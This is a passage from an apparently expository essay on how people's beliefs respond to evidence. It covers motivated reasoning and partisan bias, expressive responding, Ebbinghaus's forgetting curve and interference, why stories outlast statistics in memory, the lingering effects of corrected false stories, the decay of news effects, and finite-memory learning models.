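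Other results are mixed. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration, a smaller sample than planned. They found political bias but no sign that it was greater among more numerate people. Hutmacher (2021), in *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, had 417 people in the United States evaluate two invented studies of mask mandates in schools, and found less bias among the more numerate. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no political bias among 1,114 people who read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics.

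The claim that better reasoners are more partisan now looks doubtful. Most of these studies did find that people read data more accurately when the answer suits their side, though the effect was usually smaller than in the original study.

### Wanting something or already believing it

When people reach a conclusion they prefer, their wishes may not be the reason. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that psychologists could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning by what people already believed instead. For example, smokers may doubt a report on the dangers of smoking because they want to keep smoking, or because they already thought smoking was fairly safe.

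Prior beliefs alone can lead people to judge the same source differently. Suppose a stranger has either looked inside the urn and will report its main colour correctly, or is just tossing a coin to decide what to say. Ann and Ben consider these equally likely. The stranger says that the urn is mostly red. Ann, who was already 80% sure of this, should now be 62% sure that the stranger has looked. Ben, who thought there was only a 20% chance that the urn was mostly red, should be 29% sure. Neither cares what colour the urn is, and both have applied Bayes' rule to the same statement, but an onlooker might accuse them of trusting only people who agree with them.

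The same explanation could apply to extra scrutiny. A conservative who at first reads a table as showing that a gun ban reduced crime may check it again because the result surprises her. People would also recheck a bathroom scale that showed they had lost ten kilos overnight, even if they wanted to lose weight.

In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand objected that research on political reasoning usually compares Democrats with Republicans, who differ in their factual beliefs as well as their loyalties. In three studies, they measured people's factual beliefs beforehand and adjusted for them. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but it had no greater effect on more sophisticated reasoners, who did tend to rely more on their prior beliefs. When Stagnaro and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment in their replication, the effect of political identity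 fell only from 9 points to 8.

This favours the motivational account, but adjustment can remove only differences that researchers have measured. Two people who give the same answer about gun control may still differ in how confident they are or how much they trust researchers. A better approach is to design an experiment in which prior beliefs predict nothing.

In 1987, Kunda made an early attempt to separate the effect of motivation from that of prior belief. She gave people an article saying that caffeine was a health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while consumption made no difference among men. If the women were sceptical only because they already believed caffeine was safe, men who consumed a lot should have been sceptical too. The effect also disappeared among women when the article described the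 risk as minor. The argument assumes that men and women started with similar beliefs about caffeine, which is plausible but not certain.

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to avoid this assumption. He asked Americans for numbers that bear on political disputes, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher, or lower, than their guess, and had to judge whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

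Someone who thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be correct can't learn from either message whether its source is truthful. If she first thought there was a 50% chance that the source was truthful, she should still think so after reading the message. This is true for both Democrats and Republicans, even if their guesses are very different. If she trusts the message more when it flatters her party, her prior belief about the answer can't explain why.

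Thaler found that people trusted messages more when the messages suited their politics, on topics that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. The test depends on people correctly reporting their medians, the guesses they think are equally likely to be too high or too low. If a Republican privately thinks the murder rate was probably higher than his guess, he is right to trust a message that says it was higher. Still, this is some of the best evidence that political preferences themselves distort how people judge information.

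People may distort evidence to protect their party or their opinion of themselves, but the distortion does not seem to extend to all good news. In later experiments with more than 1,500 people, Thaler used the same method to ask about topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where nearly everyone would prefer the same answer. People trusted the good news no more than the bad. The result was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one he had found for politics and self-image.

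### Forgetting bad news about oneself

People can accept bad news at first and later disregard it. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Florian Zimmermann gave students an intelligence test and asked them how likely it was that they had ranked in the top half of their group. He then told them whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen group members, so two students who had done equally well could receive different news.

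Students who reported their beliefs soon afterwards had responded to good and bad news alike. Among those who reported them a month later, the effect of good news remained, but that of bad news had largely faded. Students who had received bad news were also worse at recalling it. Ordinary forgetting would have weakened the effects of both kinds of news, so it can't easily explain the difference.

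Zimmermann also found that a larger reward for accuracy made the difference smaller, which suggests that students could still recall some of the bad news if they had enough reason to try. An experimenter who measured beliefs only on the day of the feedback would conclude that people handle criticism well.

David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, among managers of a chain of food and drink shops. The managers competed for bonuses and regularly learned how they had ranked against one another. Despite this feedback, they predicted better results than they went on to achieve, and they remembered their past results as better than they had been. The managers with the most inflated memories also tended to make the most overconfident predictions.

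It is less clear here than in Zimmermann's experiment whether the false memory or the overconfidence came first. A manager who has forgotten an old result and honestly thinks she is good at her job will guess that the result was good, even if she has no wish to deceive herself. Her overconfidence would then be as much a cause of the false memory as a consequence. Also, someone who came near the bottom can't misremember the result as much worse.

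Kunda raises the same difficulty about a 1981 experiment in which Michael Ross and colleagues persuaded some people that frequent toothbrushing was harmful. These people then reported having brushed their teeth less often in recent weeks than people who had heard that it was healthy. They might have searched their memories for reassurance, or they might have inferred how often they had brushed from what they now believed. Huffman and his co-authors reasonably consider their own results consistent with motivated memory, but Zimmermann's evidence is stronger because his feedback was random.

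Whatever the cause, a manager with such a memory may never learn her true ability from more feedback. She remembers her good quarters but forgets the bad ones, or remembers them as better than they were, so each bad quarter lowers her opinion of herself only for a while.

### Answers that people do not believe

Some answers that seem biased may not reflect what people believe. Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of the crowd at Obama's 2009 inauguration and one of the visibly thinner crowd at Trump's, and asked which had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the thinner crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters.

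It is unlikely that one in seven Trump voters couldn't see the difference between the photographs. Many of them probably recognised the photographs, which had been widely shown in the news, and gave the answer that supported their side. Researchers call this expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading. It matters for any study that asks people what they believe, because two groups may agree about the facts more than their answers suggest.

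One way to detect this kind of reasoning is to pay people for correct answers. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics by more than half. When they also paid people a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know, the gap fell by about 80%. This second result suggests that many partisans didn't know the answer and had guessed in their party's favour, rather than believing something false or hiding a true belief.

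Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, studied why supporters of the president's party tend to rate the economy more favorably than opponents do. They proposed that people give answers that favor their party even when they know, or could work out, a less flattering answer. Payments and appeals to accuracy both reduced the partisan difference.

However, paying people does not necessarily reveal what they sincerely believe. Someone who thinks official crime figures are false may still give the official figure if the researcher will pay for it. Payment may also make people think harder, in which case their unpaid answers were careless but sincere. Either effect would narrow the gap without showing that anyone had been cheerleading.

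When the task is difficult, payment may not help at all. Before showing participants the table about masks, Chung and colleagues offered most of them a dollar for reading it correctly. These people were no more accurate than the rest. In an unplanned analysis, payment reduced political bias among conservatives and less numerate liberals but increased it among more numerate liberals. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the analysis compared so many small groups.

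A dollar is a small incentive, but Kunda suggests another reason incentives sometimes fail. Wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better method, realise it is better and can apply it when needed. A partisan who knows the unemployment figures only has to report them, but someone who has never learned to compare ratios will misread the table no matter how much she wants the dollar.

In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people were less prone to several common errors if they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Telling them afterwards made no difference, presumably because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly. But in a 1989 study by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, expecting to justify a judgment worsened the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken people's conclusions. People who expected to explain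 themselves thought harder about everything they had been told, including the irrelevant details.

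## How quickly evidence is forgotten

Zimmermann's students forgot bad news about their intelligence faster than good news, which suggests that they had a motive to forget it. But most forgetting happens without a motive, as when people forget phone numbers, film plots and the reasons for their opinions whether or not they want to remember them, and they can forget much of this within a day.

### The forgetting curve

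The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made the first careful measurements of forgetting in 1879 and 1880, with himself as the only subject. To keep meaning out of the experiment, he invented nonsense syllables and arranged them in rows of 13. He read each row aloud at speed until he could recite it. After a delay of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he learned the same rows again and calculated how much effort he had saved. If a row took 25 readings the first time and 20 the second, his savings were 20%. This method can detect memories too weak for recall, because someone who can't recite a row may still relearn it faster than a new one.

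Murre and Dros repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015). Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. The table shows his savings next to those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects in an earlier German replication.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
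| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus lost more in the first 20 minutes (42 points) than in the rest of the month (37 points). The other three curves are also steep at first and then flatten. Dros's last figure is the exception, perhaps because he learned all the lists for the 31-day test near the start, when he was learning faster. That figure is also the share of readings he saved, and measured by time, he saved 9%.

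Mack and Dros both saved more after a day than after nine hours. Since the 1920s, psychologists have suspected that sleep explains this bump. Murre and Dros think the bump is probably real, but they find it clearly in only some of the four curves and do not claim to have shown that sleep causes it.

Ebbinghaus summarised his results in a formula, where t is the delay in minutes and the logarithm is to base 10:

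savings = 1.84 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

It gives 57% after 20 minutes and 21% after 31 days. A simpler rule, that people lose the same fraction of what remains every day, fits badly. Ebbinghaus had 34% left after one day. Keeping 34% of the remainder each day would have left him with less than 0.2% after six days, but he had 25%.

Forgetting can slow down like this even if each memory fades at a constant rate. Suppose that half the facts someone learns lose 90% of their strength every day and the other half lose 5%. Average strength falls by 47.5% on the first day, but by only 13% of the remainder on the second, because most of what is left is in the slower-fading half. Murre and Dros point out that Ebbinghaus's rows mixed such items, since he learned the syllables at either end of a row much better than those in the middle.

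No single curve describes all forgetting. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, collected 916 sets of measurements from 256 papers to compare candidate curves. In earlier work they cite, Radvansky and a colleague found that poorly learned material faded quickly at first and then slowly, while well-learned material faded by about the same amount in each period. Their explanation was that someone who knows a subject well can rebuild a missing piece from the pieces that remain.

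### Similar memories compete

The passage of time may not be the main cause of forgetting. People also fail to recall a memory because similar ones get in the way, which psychologists call interference. *Bridging the Gap Between Second Language Acquisition Research and Memory Science* uses the example of a parked car. Today's parking space and yesterday's share the cue "where is my car?", so each makes the other harder to recall.

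*The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) reviews the standard experiment. People learn a list of word pairs, such as "house–rent", and then a second list that gives some of the same cue words new partners, such as "house–lease". Later they see "house" and have to supply one of the partners. They do worse than people whose second list used all new words. Psychologists call it retroactive interference when the newer pair blocks the older one, and proactive interference when the older pair blocks the newer one.

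In 1957 the American psychologist Benton Underwood argued that researchers had underrated proactive interference, in which earlier learning makes later material harder to remember. He compared experiments in which people had learned different numbers of earlier lists. Those who had learned only one list remembered roughly three-quarters of it a day later, while those who had learned many remembered a quarter or less of the latest list. Ebbinghaus, who had memorized thousands of nonsense syllables, may therefore have forgotten much faster than someone learning a single list.

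Pieces of evidence about one subject tend to look alike, so people can mix them up in memory. If Ann watches draws from one urn, she will probably remember tomorrow whether red or blue was ahead. But if she watches draws from six urns, she may remember that one gave 14 red and 6 blue but forget which one it was.

### Statistics and stories

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann measured how fast evidence loses its effect on beliefs. Their main experiment followed 985 people recruited online. Each person considered three invented products, such as a restaurant and a bicycle, and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. Any share of positive reviews was equally likely at the start, so the sensible first estimate was 50%.

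For one product, participants received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they learned whether a single review was positive or negative and read a six- or seven-sentence story about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a reviewer named Justin found that the fish looked stale, the sushi rolls fell apart and the waiter was rude. For the third product, they received no information. Participants gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, and accurate estimates gave them a chance to win $30. They knew from the start that they would need the information the next day.

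| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in estimate at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average change that remained a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| Recalled the type of information and its direction | 27% | 61% |

The losses of 73% and 32% come from the journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024). Participants' beliefs initially changed by close to the amount Bayes' rule justified, so they had understood both kinds of evidence. But a day later, the remaining change in belief was less than half as large among people who had seen a whole sample of reviews as among people who had seen one review.

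Among people who could still say what kind of information they had received and whether it was good or bad, beliefs had hardly faded, both for statistics and for stories. Among those who couldn't, beliefs had gone back almost to 50%. People therefore either recalled the information and believed roughly what they had believed the day before, or failed to recall it and started again, rather than keeping a slowly weakening impression of each product. They didn't need to remember exact figures to keep their beliefs, since only 7% of those who had read a statistic could repeat it.

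The experiment tested memory over a single day, for products that nobody would hear about again. Graeber and colleagues also excluded people who admitted writing the information down, as they had announced in advance. The percentages describe unaided memory for unimportant facts, and people presumably remember a diagnosis or a salary longer.

### Why the stories lasted longer

Stories are more vivid than statistics, and people spent longer reading them (a median of 42 seconds compared with 32). Graeber and colleagues thought that interference was a better explanation. In their model, a question acts as a cue, and every memory that resembles the right one competes with it:

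chance of recall = 1 / (1 + total similarity of the competing memories)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. If two competing memories each have a similarity of 0.8, the chance of recall is 1/2.6, or 38%. If each has a similarity of 0.2, the chance is 1/1.4, or 71%. "4 of 13 positive" is much like any other review statistic, but few other memories are similar to the one about Justin's sushi.

The researchers tested this account by varying the number of competing products. When participants saw only one product, the effects of stories and statistics faded at almost the same rate, so statistics are not inherently hard to remember. A difference appeared with three products and grew with six, even though the three extra products had no reviews and the six-product group therefore received no more information than the three-product group. As the number of products rose, people recalled statistics much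 less often, while their recall of stories changed little.

In another test, stories lost their advantage when they were all about the same subject. Everyone read a positive story about a bar's decor and negative stories about a café and a restaurant. The negative stories were about service and food for one group, and about decor for the other. A day later, 47% of the first group recalled the bar review correctly, compared with 37% of the second. The review's remaining effect on estimates was 4.4 points in the first group and 1.3 in the second.

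Similar questions increased forgetting, just as similar stories did. People forgot more about Restaurant A when the other products were Restaurants B and C than when they were a bicycle and a video game.

Finally, the researchers asked some participants who had read a statistic or a bare verdict to imagine a typical review and write it down. This added no evidence and did not change their immediate estimates. But a day later, 43% of them recalled the information correctly, compared with 33% of those who had not imagined a review, and the remaining effect on their estimates was 7.3 points instead of 5.4.

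A story about a restaurant may also be easy to recall because it resembles the question about a restaurant, though this part of the account is less settled. The 2022 version found only weak evidence for it, while the 2024 version includes it among the reasons people remember stories.

### False stories

If people remember stories better, they may also find false ones harder to discard. People often keep relying on false information after it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire, even though they remembered the correction.

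In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) compared the lingering effects of two kinds of false information. They asked 1,500 people to estimate the share of analysts who thought well of each of four invented companies. As with the products, the sensible starting estimate was 50%. For each company, participants then learned whether one analyst thought it was good or bad. For two of the companies, they also read or watched the analyst's reasons, such as the exceptional quality of the leadership. They knew there was an even chance that the analyst had been talking about a different company. They gave an estimate, found out whether the analyst had meant a different company, and estimated again.

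When the analyst had meant another company, the right answer was 50% again. Estimates were still off in the direction of the verdict, by 1.3 points after a bare verdict and 4.2 points after a verdict with a story. The researchers call the bare verdict a statistic, but it was a single opinion, so the experiment doesn't show how well people discard a false figure such as an unemployment rate.

The effect was small, four points out of a hundred, but it remained after every attempt to remove it. It remained when the correction was on the same screen as the question, and when people had to confirm that they had read the correction. It remained even when people learned, before they heard the story, that the analyst meant another company. In that version, the story still moved their answers by 3.5 points, while the verdict without the story moved them by only 0.5.

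Musolff and colleagues suggest that a glowing description of one company makes people think of other good companies they know. This raises their estimate of how good a company is likely to be, and they can't tell from the correction how far to lower it again. In support of this, stories without praise or criticism had no clear extra effect. People were also more confident after false stories than after false verdicts, although they were further from the right answer. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

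Forgetting played no part here, because people gave their final estimates straight after the correction. The experiment does not show whether the gap grows if they later forget the correction but remember the story.

### How long news and political arguments last

In 2018 the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby published an experiment in which members of the public and policy professionals read newspaper opinion pieces on subjects such as a flat tax. The articles moved readers toward the writer's view by about half a point on a seven-point scale. About half of that effect remained after ten days and was still there after a month.

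Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) gave Americans articles about climate change in several rounds. Science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate at first, but the improvement soon disappeared. Reading opinion pieces by climate sceptics could also reverse it. In the same year, John Carey and colleagues reported that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada. The effect did not last either, even among people who had seen fact-checks more than once.

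The subjects differ in ways that could explain this. An opinion piece about a flat tax may be the only thing someone reads on the matter that month. Someone who reads about climate change or COVID-19 will soon meet competing claims, so their beliefs may change back because of new evidence as well as forgetting. These experiments can't separate the two. (Conversations with chatbots have in some cases changed beliefs for two months.)

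In 2021 another team of political scientists tested partisan news in the United States by showing people articles or video clips about whether the government should break up large technology companies. One group saw coverage from Fox News, a conservative channel, which opposed the idea. Another saw coverage from its liberal rival MSNBC, which supported it. A third group saw something about food. The table shows how many more companies, out of nine, the Fox News and MSNBC groups wanted to break up than the food group did.

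| | At once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox articles | −0.21 | about 0 |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| Fox video | −0.31 | −0.11 |

The last figure could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a Fox article against legalising marijuana had, if anything, a larger effect on participants two weeks later than on the day they read it, though by then they had also chosen another article to read. These figures are too noisy to give a rate of decay, but they do show that a few minutes of news sometimes, but not always, still affects opinions a week later.

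### Does repeated exposure add up?

Most people who watch a partisan channel watch it more than once. If each day's viewing adds to what remains from earlier days, the accumulated effect could be much larger than any single experiment detects. How much larger depends on how quickly each day's effect fades.

Suppose each day's evidence moves a belief by 10 points, and 27% of the total effect remains the next day, as with the statistics about products. The effect is 10 points on the first day, 2.7 + 10 = 12.7 on the second and 13.4 on the third. It eventually levels off, as it did for Ann when she discounted her earlier evidence. It settles at about 13.7 points, where the amount forgotten each day equals the amount added. If 68% remains, as with the stories, it levels off at about 31 points.

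| Total effect just after the dose | 27% survives each day | 68% survives each day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Day 2 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Day 3 | 13.4 | 21.4 |
| Day 7 | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Eventually | 13.7 | 31.3 |

On these assumptions, the second day of statistics adds 2.7 points, and all later days together add one more point. Someone who skipped a day would lose most of what they had gained.

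A constant rate of loss is a simplification, though, and it greatly affects the result. If each dose instead faded according to Ebbinghaus's formula, 30% would be left after a day, close to the figure for statistics. But that remainder would fade so slowly that after a month of daily doses the total would be about 80 points and still rising. Beliefs probably fade faster than savings on nonsense syllables, and a tenth article making the same argument probably adds less than the first. But we can't learn from an experiment that stops after a day whether repetition has almost no effect or a large one.

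The team that studied Fox and MSNBC tried to measure directly whether the effects accumulate. In the marijuana experiment, they compared people who had read a partisan article in each of two consecutive weeks with people who had read one only in the second week. No more than 148 people had received any pair of articles. The results were compatible with two Fox articles having anywhere from 5.7 times the effect of one article to 5 times that effect in the opposite direction.

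They then calculated that if the second article worked just as well as the first, a proper test would need about 12,000 people even with the simplest design, and about 36,000 with the full design. They thought the second article would probably add less, which would require even more people. They concluded that most researchers could not afford such an experiment. The test needs so many people because one short article has a small effect, and accumulation is measured as a difference between small effects. Messages with larger effects would be easier to test, but we would learn less about ordinary news from them.

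### How to slow forgetting

People remember something longer if they practise recalling it than if they reread it. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled slightly more, 81% compared with 75%. A week later, they recalled much less, 42% compared with 56%.

When people practise recalling only some of what they know, they get worse at recalling related things. Kliegl and Bäuml describe experiments in which people learn several kinds of fruit and then practise recalling "orange". They remember "orange" better afterwards, but they remember "banana" worse than if they had practised no fruit. An advocate who keeps rehearsing the evidence for one side may likewise forget the evidence for the other. Practice also does not protect a memory from the effects of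 later learning. In the word-pair experiments of *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, people who had practised recalling the first list until they knew it perfectly still forgot more of it as they learned the second.

Spreading study out also helps. In 2008 Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people and had them review the facts once, after a gap of up to three and a half months. The best gap depended on how long people needed to remember the facts. It was a day or two for a test a week after the review, and between about 18 and 36 days for a test a year after it.

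In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments, with nearly 12,000 people in total, on warning people about misinformation before they see it. Written and video warnings could still work after a month. Their effect faded over time, but follow-ups designed to strengthen people's memory of a warning restored some of it.

A reminder of an old claim can also help people remember its replacement. Kliegl and Bäuml report that interference can disappear, or even turn into an advantage, if people notice that "house" has a new partner, recall the old partner, and later remember noticing the change. This suggests a correction should state which earlier claim it replaces.

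The experiments on reviews suggest some simpler measures. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann advise communicators to combine statistics with fitting anecdotes, and to present bare facts shortly before people must act on them. After the study of false stories, Zimmermann also recommended answering such stories with equally emotional true ones, according to ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026). The study did not test that remedy, and the risk is that the same technique would help a misleading anecdote as much as a representative one.

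People don't have to remember evidence if they consult a written record of it. The detectives in Siena had every earlier clue on the screen, but they still went back to 50% after an irrelevant one.

### Beliefs that outlast their grounds

People often keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it, although those in the review experiment lost both. In 1995 Milton Lodge, Marco Steenbergen and Shawn Brau published an experiment in which people read about two candidates' policies and gave their opinions of the candidates up to a month later. They had forgotten most of the policies, but their opinions still reflected what they had read. Lodge and his co-authors argued that voters update their impression of a candidate with each piece of information, then keep the impression and forget the information.

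The difference may lie in what people had reason to remember. Only 1.5% of people in the review experiment mentioned the estimate they had given the day before, and a probability for a fictional bicycle is easy to forget. "I like her" is easier to remember about a candidate, and people are used to needing impressions like that.

People can keep a belief after forgetting their evidence for it, which philosophers call the problem of forgotten evidence. Alvin Goldman gave the example of Sally, who once read in the science section of a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it, but has forgotten where she learned it. Goldman thought her belief was justified because she had acquired it properly, even though she could no longer defend it. He thought it would be unjustified if she had read it in a disreputable tabloid, although she might feel the same about it. Gilbert Harman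 argued that people have to hold beliefs without remembering the grounds for them, since keeping track of the grounds for every belief would clutter their minds.

Sally's belief can be accurate and lasting, but she will find it hard to correct. If the newspaper withdraws the article, she may read the notice without realising that it affects her belief. Ann would have the same trouble with the urn if she remembered only that red was ahead by 20. If she then learned that someone had painted some of Tuesday's balls, she would not know how many to subtract.

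## What a learner with limited memory can achieve

Even "red is ahead by 20" may be more than Ann can remember. If the urn is mostly red, the lead keeps growing, so an exact count needs room for larger and larger numbers. Suppose she can remember only one of a fixed number of summaries, such as "probably red", "no idea" and "probably blue". Mathematicians and economists have worked out how often such a learner can be right if the evidence never ends and she uses her memory as well as possible.

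### The finite-state learner

*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) describes a learner with N memory states. After each signal, she either stays in her current state or moves to another, following a rule that depends only on that state and the new signal. A second rule determines which hypothesis she would choose in each state. She keeps no other record and doesn't know how many signals she has seen.

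With two memory states and the 60% urns, Ann can do no better than remember the colour of the last ball. She will name the right urn 60% of the time, whether she has seen one ball or a million.

Her rule must stay the same over time because a clock would act as extra memory. Cover had already found that four memory states are enough for a learner with a clock. She remembers which colour she currently favours and whether the present run of balls is unbroken. She changes her mind only after an unbroken run of the other colour, and she uses the clock to determine how long that run must be. If the required length grows at a suitable rate, eventually only the urn's main colour still produces such runs.

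Without a clock, some error always remains. Hellman and Cover calculated the lowest error rate that a learner can approach, and showed that in general no rule quite reaches it. In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, the economist Andrea Wilson (2003) added a small, fixed probability after each signal that the evidence stops and the learner has to choose a hypothesis. A best rule then exists, and Wilson worked out what it looks like when the learner expects a very long run of evidence. *Econometrica* published the final version (Wilson, 2014).

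### Why the learner should almost stop listening

Suppose Ann has three memory states and starts in the middle one. From there, drawing a red ball moves her to the red end, and drawing a blue ball moves her to the blue end. What should she do if she is at the red end and draws a blue ball?

The table compares four answers for an urn that is 60% one colour, assuming she guesses at random when she is in the middle. Except in the last row, the figures are the long-run shares of time she spends in each state.

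| When an opposing ball arrives at an end state, she leaves | Right end | Middle | Wrong end | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 47% | 32% | 21% | 63% |
| one time in 10 | 66% | 4% | 29% | 68% |
| one time in 100 | 69% | 0.5% | 31% | 69% |
| never | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If she always leaves, she spends nearly a third of her time in the middle, where she knows nothing. She avoids this by leaving less often. But if she never leaves, she keeps the opinion she formed from the first ball, whatever she draws later.

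Occasionally leaving an end works because the evidence then helps her in two ways. If the urn is mostly red, she sees opposing balls 1.5 times as often at the blue end as at the red end, so she leaves the wrong end more readily. When she reaches the middle, the next ball is 1.5 times as likely to send her to the correct end as to the wrong one. Together these make her 2.25 times as likely to be at the correct end as at the wrong one, which is a probability of 69%. A learner who never leaves gets only the second advantage.

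Each extra memory state adds another factor of 1.5. If p is the probability that a signal points to the truth, the chance of a right choice approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^(N − 1))

Wilson proves that no rule can do better. The chance of leaving an end state has to be tiny, but much larger than the chance that the evidence stops. If Ann expects about a million balls and leaves an end state after one in a thousand opposing balls, she will still leave hundreds of times before she has to choose.

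With three memory states, she is only 69% sure of her opinion at an end state, though anyone who watched her for a few dozen balls would probably conclude that her mind was closed. She would also have no reason to break her own rule. When she is at an end state and sees an opposing ball, staying and leaving are equally good for her, so she can choose between them at random.

Randomness can replace counting. Leaving at random, one time in a hundred, resembles leaving after a hundred opposing balls, but it requires no memory for a count. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that the saving has no upper limit. For any memory size, there are problems in which every rule of that size without randomness does barely better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman,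 1972) shows that for any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, and this addition is negligible for a learner with a large memory.

### How much a few memory states can do

The next table applies the formula to larger memories, again with the 60% urns and endless evidence.

| Memory states | Always leaves an end state | Never leaves | Leaves very rarely |
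|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 73% | 69% | 84% |
| 9 | 86% | 84% | 96% |

A learner who never leaves wastes about half of her memory. With nine memory states, she does only as well as the best learner with five.

A learner with only nine memory states can be right 96% of the time. How she uses her memory matters more than its size. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) compares the best rules with remembering the latest signals exactly. Someone who remembers the colours of the last three balls needs eight memory states, one for each possible sequence. If she goes with the majority colour, she is right 65% of the time. Someone who uses eight states as Wilson recommends is right 94% of the time, although she can't say what colour any particular ball was.

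Weak evidence is a much bigger problem. If the urns are 51% one colour, a learner with nine states can be right at most 58% of the time. Someone with perfect memory would eventually be practically certain, but this learner never will, however long she waits. She would need 82 states to be right 96% of the time.

A learner with limited memory also gains less from evidence if she starts with a strong opinion. If Ann has two memory states and is 80% sure that the urn is mostly red, Hellman and Cover's formula for unequal priors implies that she should ignore the balls and keep her opinion. Endless evidence raises her chance of being right from 80% to only 80.3% if she has three states, and to 97% if she has nine.

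These figures are upper limits, because reaching them requires the learner to know how strong the signals are and set her chance of leaving an end state accordingly. They don't predict what people do, though Wilson argues that the best rule resembles known biases. Moving up one memory state multiplies Ann's odds by 2.25, as if she had seen two red balls instead of one. She is therefore overconfident after a little evidence, and underconfident after a lot because her beliefs can't go beyond those of the end states.

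People underreact to large samples, as Wilson's account predicts. But the account also implies that someone with three memory states who starts at even odds will be 69% sure after one red ball from a 60% urn. In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, people who saw one card from a deck with the same composition judged the card's strength as evidence about correctly. The experiment is not a decisive test, because they may have treated it as a short task with no reason to plan for thousands of cards.

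### Two learners who see the same balls

Limited memory can also make two people's beliefs diverge for a while. In an example of Wilson's, two learners have four memory states each, which with the 60% urns correspond to beliefs of 23%, 40%, 60% and 77% that the urn is mostly red. Ann starts at 60% and Ben at 40%, and they both see a blue ball followed by two red ones.

| | Start | Blue | Red | Red | Bayes' rule |
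|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 69% |
| Ben | 40% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 50% |

The blue ball moves Ben to the blue end, where he almost certainly ignores the two red balls. Ann still has room to move, so she responds to all three. Both end up more confident in their original opinions, although the evidence slightly favours red and neither of them wants a particular answer.

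The order of the balls matters too. If Ben had seen the red balls first, he would have reached the red end and ignored the blue ball. Wilson proves that early signals have the most influence over short periods. Over long periods the latest signals matter most, because by then the learner has left the end states many times and her memory no longer reflects where she began.

For the same reason, Ann and Ben do not stay on opposite sides forever. After enough balls, their starting points no longer matter, and each is right 77% of the time. But they leave the end states at different, random moments, so even after a million shared observations, there is about a 35% chance at any given time that one is at the red end and the other at the blue end. Under the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, that chance would be almost zero by then.

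Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) obtain similar effects in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* by assuming that each signal takes a little effort to absorb. Once someone is fairly confident, another signal is no longer worth the effort, so they stop reading. Two people who start with slightly different beliefs can stop at different points in the same evidence, one convinced by the early part and the other by the later part. So someone who stops listening once they feel sure isn't necessarily short of memory.

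### Mixed evidence and more than two possibilities

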